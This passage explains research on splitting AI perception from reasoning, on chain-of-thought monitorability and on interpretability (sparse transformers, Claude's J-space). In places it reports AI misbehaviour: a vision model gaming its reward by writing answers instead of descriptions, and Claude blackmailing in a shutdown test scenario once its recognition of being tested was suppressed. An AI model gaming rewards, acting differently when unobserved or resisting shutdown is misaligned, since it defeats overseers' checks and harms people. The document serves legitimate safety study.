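In 2024, Qiao, Duan and colleagues introduced *Prism*, a framework of this kind that is unrelated to the Go-playing agent of the same name. The language model first reads the question and writes a note on what to look for. For "What is the value of the smallest bar?", the note is "the heights of all bars and their values". The vision model describes the picture using this note, without receiving the question, and the language model answers from the description.

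The note helps because no description covers everything in a picture. On MMStar, a set of multiple-choice questions that can't be answered without the picture, descriptions by OpenAI's GPT-4o led to the right answer 54.5% of the time with notes and 48.4% with only a general instruction to describe the scene.

One question asks where the rug in a living room is: next to the door, under the table, in front of the window or under the couch. A small vision model that the researchers had trained to write descriptions produced a long paragraph covering the lamp, the cushions, the framed flowers and even the light switch. It described the rug only as grey and white, patterned and on the floor. The language model wrongly chose "in front of the window". GPT-4o's description of the same photograph placed the rug in front of the sofa and partly under it, and the language model correctly chose "under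 the couch".

The first description contained nothing false about the rug, so someone reading only the text would have found nothing to correct. A paragraph can omit any property without leaving a visible gap, whereas a scene table like the ones for CLEVR at least has a position column to fill in for every object it lists.

### Holding one stage fixed

Because the two stages communicate only through text, researchers can keep one and replace the other. The table shows accuracy on MMStar when each vision model answers directly from the picture and when GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, answers from the vision model's descriptions.

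| Vision model | Answers directly | GPT-3.5 answers from its description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.6% | 54.5% |
| InternVL-Chat-v1.5 | 57.1% | 48.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 34 billion parameters | 51.6% | 44.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 7 billion parameters | 37.6% | 40.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.5, 7 billion parameters | 33.1% | 38.1% |

The two small models score higher when GPT-3.5 does the reasoning, which suggests that their own reasoning was limiting their scores. The two versions of LLaVA-NeXT are 14 points apart when they answer directly but less than 4 points apart when GPT-3.5 answers from their descriptions, so most of the larger version's advantage seems to come from reasoning.

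When GPT-3.5 answered from GPT-4o's image descriptions, GPT-3.5 was the weak point. Accuracy rose to 59.3% when Llama 3 70B read the descriptions instead. When GPT-4o both wrote the descriptions and answered from them, it reached 61%, compared with 61.6% when it answered directly. Using descriptions therefore lowered its average accuracy only slightly on this test. However, the questions are multiple-choice, and a rough description is often enough to pick one of four options.

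These scores depend on the language model as well as on perception. If the language model declines to answer because the description lacks detail, *Prism* counts this as a failure of perception. But a better language model can answer more questions correctly from the same descriptions, as Llama 3 did.

### Rewarding the useful description

In *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a vision model to write descriptions that lead to right answers. They call the system RAPID (RACRO in an earlier version of the paper). The vision model receives the question, along with an instruction not to answer it.

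For each picture and question, the vision model writes four descriptions, and a language model tries to answer from each one. A description earns a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then compares the four:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Descriptions with a positive advantage become more likely. If only one of the four leads to the right answer, the average reward is 0.25, so only that description has a positive advantage.

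In one example, a pie chart shows how many pupils a school has in each grade, and the question is what percentage are in Grade 2. Before this training, a small vision model's description only repeated the question. Afterwards, it listed 79, 96, 73, 58 and 91 pupils for Grades 1 to 5. From those numbers a language model can calculate 96 / 397, or about 24%. When people compared 100 pairs of descriptions, they preferred the trained model's description in 62 cases and the other in 6.

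A useful description can still contain mistakes. Given a chart of fuel consumption, the trained model listed each car's miles per gallon, including the figure for the car in the question. It then added that the image had no information about fuel consumption for a specific car.

Across seven tests of mathematical and scientific reasoning with pictures, a vision model with 7 billion parameters averaged 42.0% on its own. Adding a separate language model, Qwen3-8B, raised this to 47.5%, and training the vision model in two ways raised it to 53.2%. The final system doesn't fully separate perception from reasoning, because the language model also receives the vision model's own attempt at an answer, with an instruction to repeat it unless there is enough evidence that it is wrong. Some of the 53.2% may therefore come from these attempts rather than from the descriptions. The researchers left the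 attempts out when calculating rewards, because the language model could rely on them and ignore the description.

Models that reason over the image directly did better. Keye-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, both built around the same Qwen3-8B, averaged 58.6% and 60.3%. Gou and colleagues point out that training those models took roughly a thousand times as much computing as training theirs. Their comparison leaves out the computing used to build the vision model they started from.

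In return, the split makes the reasoning part replaceable. The researchers trained the vision model with one language model and then paired it with others, and the benefit of the training remained. Engineers can therefore keep the vision model and switch language models whenever a better one appears, whereas in the eye-scan system they replaced the perception part.

### When the description contains the answer

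The reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, so the vision model can also earn it by solving the problem and writing down the solution. This happened during training. The share of outputs containing a description fell quickly, and the model did not get better at describing pictures.

Gou and colleagues therefore deducted 0.1 from the reward whenever an output led to the right answer but contained no description. Such an output still receives 0.9, while an accurate description receives 0 if the language model reasons from it incorrectly. The deduction therefore discourages solutions without descriptions only when descriptions of the same image also tend to lead to the right answer. It worked fairly well. Over 95% of outputs contained a description during the first 150 training steps, and average accuracy was 53.2%, compared with 52.2% without the deduction.

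The researchers also checked 400 outputs by hand and found 19 that were not valid descriptions. The automatic check had missed 5 of these, including one that began as a description but went on to calculate the circumference of a circle. They call the check highly accurate, which is true across all 400 outputs but not for the invalid descriptions it was meant to catch.

The audit also counted a description as valid if it contained the answer. One question asks whether South Carolina has the highest value in the South on a shaded map. The trained model's description gives the state's shade and then adds that this is not the highest value in the region. So the audit shows that the trained model still described images after training, but it doesn't show that the language model worked out the answers.

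Keeping answers out of a description entirely is difficult because a good description sometimes has to include them. If the question is what time a clock shows, a description of the clock will probably give the time. Gou and colleagues tried penalising any output that contained part of a solution and report that accuracy fell to 51.1%. However, the scores they print for this version match those for two other experiments on all seven tests, which looks like a copying mistake.

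A description that states the answer resembles leakage in the bird models, but a reader can see it. A hidden code is less likely here because the language model stays unchanged during training, so it can't learn a special meaning for the vision model's wording.

Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing with You*, use a stricter rule. A single model takes turns at describing the picture and answering the question, and another language model checks whether each description gives away the answer. The reward is

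reward = (1 − leak) × share of right answers

where leak is 1 if the checker finds the answer in the description and 0 otherwise. A description that leads to six right answers out of eight earns 0.75, or nothing if it contains the answer. The rule depends on the checker, which would also have to decide what to do about the clock.

They also found that a model given both the picture and the description too early in training tends to ignore the description. They therefore withheld the picture from the answering role for the first 40 of 200 training steps and provided it afterward, so the finished system can use information in the picture that the description lacks.

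Using one description to answer several questions also discourages smuggled answers. *CapRL* (2025) rewards a description according to how well a text-only model answers multiple-choice questions about the picture. If a question asks for the colour of a frisbee, the phrase "red frisbee" is enough. But the reward also favours descriptions that mention everything. *CapRL++* (2026) reports that descriptions kept getting longer during training unless the reward also limited their length. *CCCaption* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning has led to wordy descriptions and severe hallucinations (details that are not in the picture).

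The language model that supplies the reward also affects what the descriptions leave out. When Gou and colleagues used a stronger model, descriptions shrank from about 654 tokens to 153, and the finished system became less accurate. They suspect that the stronger model could often succeed with a brief description, so training rewarded descriptions that omitted details.

### Errors of seeing and errors of reasoning

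The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Researchers often treat ARC as a test of reasoning. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that models fail at such puzzles mainly because they misread the pictures.

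In one study, a model described each image in a puzzle separately, so that no description could reveal a rule that depends on comparing images. The model then tried to solve the puzzle with the descriptions added. On Mini-ARC, a simplified version of ARC, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 8% to 20%. On Bongard-LOGO, where the solver has to find what a group of line drawings has in common, it rose from 62% to 73%. The study also tested LLaVA-1.5, a weaker model, on ACRE, where the solver has to work out which objects make a board light up. LLaVA-1.5's success rate rose from 22% to 34.5% with its own descriptions and to 82.5% with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o reached 93% directly from the images.

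The researchers then read the models' written reasoning for a sample of puzzles and recorded the first step that went wrong.

| Puzzles and model | Puzzles checked | Errors of seeing | Errors of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, GPT-4o, images only | 50 | 39 | 5 |
| Mini-ARC, GPT-4o, descriptions added | 50 | 24 | 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO, GPT-4o, images only | 100 | 32 | 6 |
| Bongard-LOGO, GPT-4o, descriptions added | 100 | 13 | 14 |
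| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5, images only | 50 | 32 | 6 |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5, own descriptions added | 50 | 25 | 7 |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5, GPT-4o's descriptions added | 50 | 0 | 9 |

With images only, 103 of the 120 errors (86%) were perception errors. This count probably understates the problems with reasoning, because when a model misreads a grid, the error is attributed to perception even if the model would also have got the rule wrong. On Mini-ARC, the descriptions reduced perception errors by 15, but reasoning errors rose by 8.

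Wang and colleagues' claim that the whole improvement comes from better perception is too strong, because the two-stage version also gives the model more text to work with before it answers. The model also still receives the images in the second stage, so the experiment doesn't show how well it could reason from words alone.

The balance between perception and reasoning errors depends on the task, the model and how the model is trained. Small models in *Prism* gained from better reasoning, while GPT-4o gained from better perception on ARC-style grids. Miao and colleagues compared two ways of training the same model on WeMath, a set of maths problems with pictures. Rewarding only the final answer reduced perception errors by 7.6%, and rewarding useful descriptions as well reduced them by 39.2%.

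GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 are old models, so these counts should not be applied to current ones. A high ARC score from a newer model wouldn't necessarily mean that the perception problem has gone away. *EasyARC* (2025) points out that language models usually receive ARC grids as text. The grid is written as rows of numbers, one for each colour, so the model has no image to misread.

Such a text includes every cell, but Wang and colleagues note that people find the puzzles much harder in this form. A shape that is obvious in the picture no longer stands out in the numbers. *EasyARC* gives the example of a puzzle that looks like stacked rectangles but would take a convoluted description to explain. A description can therefore fail by leaving out a fact, like the position of the rug, or by including every fact in a form that hides the pattern.

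A system can also solve many of these puzzles without describing them in words. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) trained an image network to turn one grid directly into another. The network solved 60.4% of the puzzles in ARC-1, close to the average for people, but it produces no description for a user to inspect.

### Written reasoning within one model

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is known as a chain of thought. It can look just like the text in a two-stage system, with a description of the picture followed by a series of deductions. But the text plays a different role:

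two-stage system: answer = R(question, description)

single model: answer = M(question, image, written reasoning)

In the two-stage system, R has no access to the image, so if the description leaves out the rug's position, R can only guess it. The single model M still has the image when it answers, so it can use details that its written reasoning never mentions, or ignore that reasoning. The driving model ignored its reasoning when it wrote correct reasons for going one way and then planned a path the other way.

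Even in a strict two-stage system, the description is the only required step. The language model may write a chain of thought after reading the description, but its answer need not depend on that text. It may also answer from general knowledge, such as where rugs usually are.

A network does a limited amount of computing for each token, so in a long calculation it may need to write intermediate results in its chain of thought and read them back. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier work showing that the written steps become a necessary part of the computation on sufficiently difficult tasks. On easier tasks, the model can reach the answer without them.

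*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, calls this readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. People can monitor the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. The opportunity is fragile because changes to training rewards could make the text less informative, and because developers could adopt designs that do their intermediate reasoning in vectors instead of words, which would leave no reasoning to read.

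*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes tracking the legibility and coverage of models' written reasoning as the models change. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Another language model can rate both with little effort. A high rating would not prove that the model used the text, since a model could write a clear and complete argument for an answer it had reached in some other way. Testing whether the model used the text requires changing the written steps and checking whether the answer changes.

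## Looking for separate parts inside one network

In a two-stage system, engineers choose where the description goes and what can pass through it. Training might also produce separate parts inside a single network, or researchers might change the training to encourage them. How promising this is depends partly on why networks are hard to read.

### Are the matrices to blame?

A layer's weights form a matrix, or grid of numbers, and critics sometimes call neural networks "giant inscrutable matrices". Many of these critics think developers should build safer AI from something else. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), the blogger 1a3orn argues that there is probably nothing better.

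1a3orn starts with the historical record, while admitting that it isn't proof. Intelligent animals think with vast numbers of simple connected units, and neural networks took only a few years to overtake the translation, speech and vision systems that programmers had spent decades designing by hand.

1a3orn considers matrices the easiest systems of this kind to study. A network's weights are stored in a file, and its operations run in a fixed order. Brain cells, by contrast, fire at separate moments, so anyone interpreting them has to track timing, and even measuring the strength of one connection could take a huge amount of work.

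1a3orn attributes the remaining difficulty to what the networks learn. A model that predicts all kinds of human writing needs some representation of whatever people write about, so any other kind of model that predicted text as well as GPT-4 would also be hard to understand. Rudin's three rules for predicting re-arrest are readable partly because there are only three. With 50 million rules, a person could read any one of them and still not know what the whole system would do.

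One commenter argued that interpretability research already assumes that a higher-level description exists. If researchers can translate a trained network into readable steps, then a readable system with the same abilities is possible, and it makes sense to ask whether someone could write it directly. 1a3orn answered that such a system could exist without anyone being able to find it. For example, many networks are exactly equivalent to a decision tree, but the tree may be enormous, and methods that grow trees from data might never find it. Another reader pointed out that hand-written chess evaluators were respectable before networks replaced them.

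This exchange is about replacing neural networks, which is a much bigger step than dividing them. In the same discussion, 1a3orn agreed that narrow channels between networks could make a system easier to interpret, though perhaps only up to a point. The claim about text can also be tested, because if the difficulty comes entirely from what a network learns, two networks that predict the same text equally well should be equally hard to interpret.

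### Why internal parts might share a format

Another argument from the same forum gives a reason to expect readable messages inside a network that nobody divided into parts. Suppose a customer can supply any material and an artist can make any statue. To work together, they need messages that mean the same thing every time. If there are too many possible statues to give each one a number, the messages will probably have reusable parts, such as one for how many people the statue shows and one for each person's expression.

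The same problem would arise between two specialised parts of a network, so training should give them a consistent format for what they exchange. Researchers who worked out this format could read every message in it, including new ones. Editing a message should also have fewer side effects than editing weights, because messages only carry information between the parts.

A programmer objected that working software often has no clear boundaries between its parts. One function in the MySQL database runs in almost every query, has more than 1,500 lines and refers to hundreds of variables. It developed over twenty years of improvements, each using whatever variable was most convenient, and training a neural network may take similar shortcuts. Another reader commented that if two parts of a network already share a format, a third can connect to them more easily by learning that format than if all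 three had to learn a new one. There is therefore more reason to expect shared formats than fully separate modules.

### Making connections expensive

Researchers can also push a network towards separate parts by making connections costly. In 2023, Liu, Gan and Tegmark proposed brain-inspired modular training, which gives every neuron a position in space and penalises long connections:

loss = prediction error + λ Σ dᵢⱼ |wᵢⱼ|

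Here wᵢⱼ is the weight between neurons i and j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A weight of 0.5 adds 0.5λ to the loss at distance 1 and 2λ at distance 4. The method also swaps neurons when this shortens their connections. On small tasks such as computing simple formulas, the networks could separate into pieces visible in a drawing. The pieces were unlabeled, so someone still had to work out what each one did. The modules in neural module networks, by contrast, were named in advance but did not always do what their names described.

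In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI applied a stricter limit to language models. These models were transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until the sparsest models had only about 1 in 1,000 left. They also limited activations so that about 1 in 4 was nonzero.

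Sparse weights should reduce superposition, the suspected overlap of many concepts in the same neurons, because a neuron with only a few connections has little capacity to represent many concepts.

Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it, where a circuit is a set of neurons and other internal values and the connections between them. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation and required a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

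The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss on the same training code, so the difference must come from how the models were built and trained. This is evidence against 1a3orn's explanation, at least for small models.

### How the model closes a quotation mark

One task is to close a string of text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model does this with two neurons and one attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each token has a key and a value, and the current token has a query. The head gives each token the weight

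exp(query × key) / sum of exp(query × key) over all tokens

and outputs the weighted average of the values.

In the first layer, one neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, the attention head uses the first neuron's signal as the key and the second neuron's as the value. The query is always positive. With invented numbers and a query of 1, the calculation looks like this:

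| Token | Is it a quotation mark? (key) | Which kind? (value) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| print | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |
| Opening bracket and double mark | 5 | 2 | 98.0% |
| hello | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |
| world | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |

The output is 0.98 × 2 = 1.96, which raises the logit of the double mark. If the string had opened with a single mark, the value would have been −2 and the output −1.96, which favours the single mark.

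The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its first layer detects the mark and a later layer uses the result, which resembles a small perception stage followed by a decision. This division is specific to one task. The parts involved have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of those connections serve other purposes, and some of the parts respond to other things elsewhere in the training text.

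Other circuits are less tidy, such as the one that determines whether the model closes one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and the model closes two if the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with 2 open brackets among 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model closes both. With 40 tokens the average is only 0.05, so the model will probably close just one, which is wrong.

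Gao and colleagues found this error in the complete model, and similarly capable ordinary models made it too. The researchers also fooled the model into closing two brackets on a flat list by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. These tests support the explanation more strongly than the circuit's small size does, because the researchers used the explanation to predict mistakes that nobody had seen.

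The model uses two attention heads to track whether a variable is a set or a string. The first copies the variable's name onto the token that shows its type. When the variable appears again, the second searches for the name and retrieves the type. Together they work much like a lookup table, although nobody programmed one into the model.

### The cost of sparse weights

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Making a model sparser without changing its size makes it easier to understand but less capable. Making it larger without adding nonzero weights improves both interpretability and capability, but Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this limit. Steerling-8B is far larger, but its concept layer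 explains only the last step.

Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse networks ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones. So 1a3orn's practical claim, that nothing much more readable can replace today's large models, has held up better than the explanation for it. The researchers also studied only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They expect the circuits for complex behaviour in capable models to be extremely large.

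One way around this drawback is to use a sparse model to study an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at every layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These preliminary results suggest that a readable network could help researchers understand one that people use in practice.

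### Checking the circuits and the weights

A small circuit that performs a task may not be the mechanism the full model uses. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on short stories and mostly confirmed that their circuits are smaller. Drori then tested a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The model had no reason to have learned this task, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that performed it with over 95% accuracy. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes.

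Another of Drori's tasks is to predict the final pronoun in sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The pronoun refers to the first person. In the examples used to search for circuits, the two names always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero, so they were not doing what the model did.

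These results are evidence against the search method, not against sparse training. Drori also turned off the neurons outside the circuit, while Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. Drori suspects that using averages would have given more faithful circuits, but those circuits had around 100 nodes even for choosing a pronoun. This criticism applies less to the bracket circuit than to most, because the full model made the mistakes predicted from the circuit.

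In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time, without choosing a task, and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, for example near words like "shouted" and "called".

A rule passes if restoring a removed weight only where the rule applies reverses at least 75% of the increase in loss, and restoring it only everywhere else reverses at most 25%. For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.002, which reverses 80% of the increase. Restoring it only everywhere else lowers the loss to 2.009, which reverses 10%, so the rule passes. A rule that applies to more than half of all tokens fails automatically.

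On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI model reliably passed the paper's strictest test, as did 9.6% in Drori's sparse model. Only 1.5% passed in an ordinary model with the same design as Drori's, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small ordinary model trained on general text. The paper's abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12% to 31%, which doesn't come from the strictest test. Sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe, but most still have no good description, and a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what it contributes.

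### Testing a method for reading ordinary networks

The usual way to look for concepts in an ordinary network is a sparse autoencoder, the tool behind the Golden Gate Bridge feature. It takes a layer's activations x, converts them into a much longer list in which only a few entries are nonzero, and tries to rebuild x from that list:

x ≈ D × TopK(E × x + b) + c

E, D, b and c are learned. TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each column of D is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. Nobody knows which features an ordinary network uses, so a good reconstruction could still be made of the wrong ones.

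In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small language model with five layers of 8,192 neurons, where only the 8 most active neurons in each layer can contribute at any token. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of a sample of neurons, then used them to predict whether new passages would activate those neurons. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% when it did the same for an ordinary network with the same loss, and 50% for guessing. Here too, two networks predicted text equally well but were not equally readable. Greater readability again involved a tradeoff, because the sparse network needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the ordinary one.

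The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer, with the correct number of neurons and the correct K. Its closest matches to the true directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the output from itself, reached 0.709. Both tools partly recovered the true directions, but the autoencoder's were often far from the ones the network used. The test covers only one layer of a small model trained on children's stories, so it doesn't show how well either tool works on a large model.

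### A shared workspace inside Claude

Large language models are not trained to divide into readable parts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models nevertheless developed something like a shared internal interface. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes work separately, and a small amount of information enters a workspace that all of them can use. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists behind that theory, note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions, while they wrote their commentary.

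Gurnee and colleagues looked for parts of the hidden state that the model could put into words. Every layer has its own version of the hidden state h, and a small change to it affects the final hidden state, both at the current token and at later ones. The researchers measured these effects and averaged them over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

They then scored every token y with the model's ordinary output weights W_y. Apart from a rescaling step, the score is

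score of y = W_y · (J h)

A high score means that the current hidden state generally makes the model more likely to say that token, now or later.

Averaging over prompts removes effects that are specific to one prompt. Suppose a small change in one direction raises the logit of "spider" by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 in three prompts, for an average of 0.3. A change in another direction raises it by 0.9 in the first prompt but lowers it by 0.8 and 0.1 in the other two, for an average of 0. Only the first direction is consistently connected with the word, because the second direction's effect depends on the context.

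This gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary, but only about 25 are active above chance at any moment. Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of these few directions the J-space, which accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the hidden state.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" scores highly in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the hidden state and left the rest alone, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

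Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer itself. This suggests that the model uses the concept to work out the answer, and makes it less likely that the swap worked only because the direction for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8".

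The researchers also estimated each hidden concept with a separate method and split the estimate into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part held only about 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28% of trials. That fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the swap from affecting the J-space in later layers.

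The best evidence for a shared format is that one edit works for several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. In a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the edits. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. Most failures involved concepts that were already weak in the J-space, so the model may have been using a different representation for them.

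The J-space can also hold things that affect behaviour without appearing in the output. In one test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The model's recognition that it was in a test had therefore been suppressing some bad behaviour, although the model still did not attempt blackmail in most runs after the directions were removed.

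### What doesn't pass through it

Much of the model's work bypasses the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. The swap also didn't stop it from noticing a French sentence inserted into the text.

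The same information can appear in the J-space during one task but not another. When the model continued a text with lines of equal width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping the numbers had no effect. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to say. The model did almost as well as before at classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. It failed almost completely on questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step, and its translations and summaries got much worse. Its accuracy on school maths problems fell far less when it wrote out its steps, which supports the idea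 that a chain of thought can replace work the model would otherwise do internally.

### Whether this separates perception from reasoning

In the first third of the layers, the J-space holds little that makes sense, and in the last few it mainly shows the next token. This looks like a perception stage followed by reasoning and then output. One experiment that doesn't use J supports part of this interpretation. The researchers replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of the input vectors for two countries. In the early layers, the hidden state varied smoothly with the blend. From just over a third of the way through the network, it was close to the state for one country or the other, as if the model had identified the country by then.

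However, the Spanish passage shows that the model can read a text and continue it without using the J-space for the language. The division separates information that many tasks can use from information that stays within particular routines, and both kinds depend on perception. Gurnee and colleagues say there are "no obviously separable input processors". The first third of the layers might also contain readable concepts in a form that J fails to detect, since J compares every layer with the distant final one.

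The readable part is also an incomplete description of what the model perceived. J has directions only for single-token concepts, and some of its top words make no sense to the researchers. Even a sensible list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the items are related, whereas CLEVR's scene tables record which property belongs to which object.

Every later layer in Claude receives the whole hidden state, whereas the referral network for eye scans receives only the map. The J-space is a small part of that hidden state, so the rest is a very large side channel. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could become so well practised that it bypasses the J-space, and someone checking only the words there would miss it.
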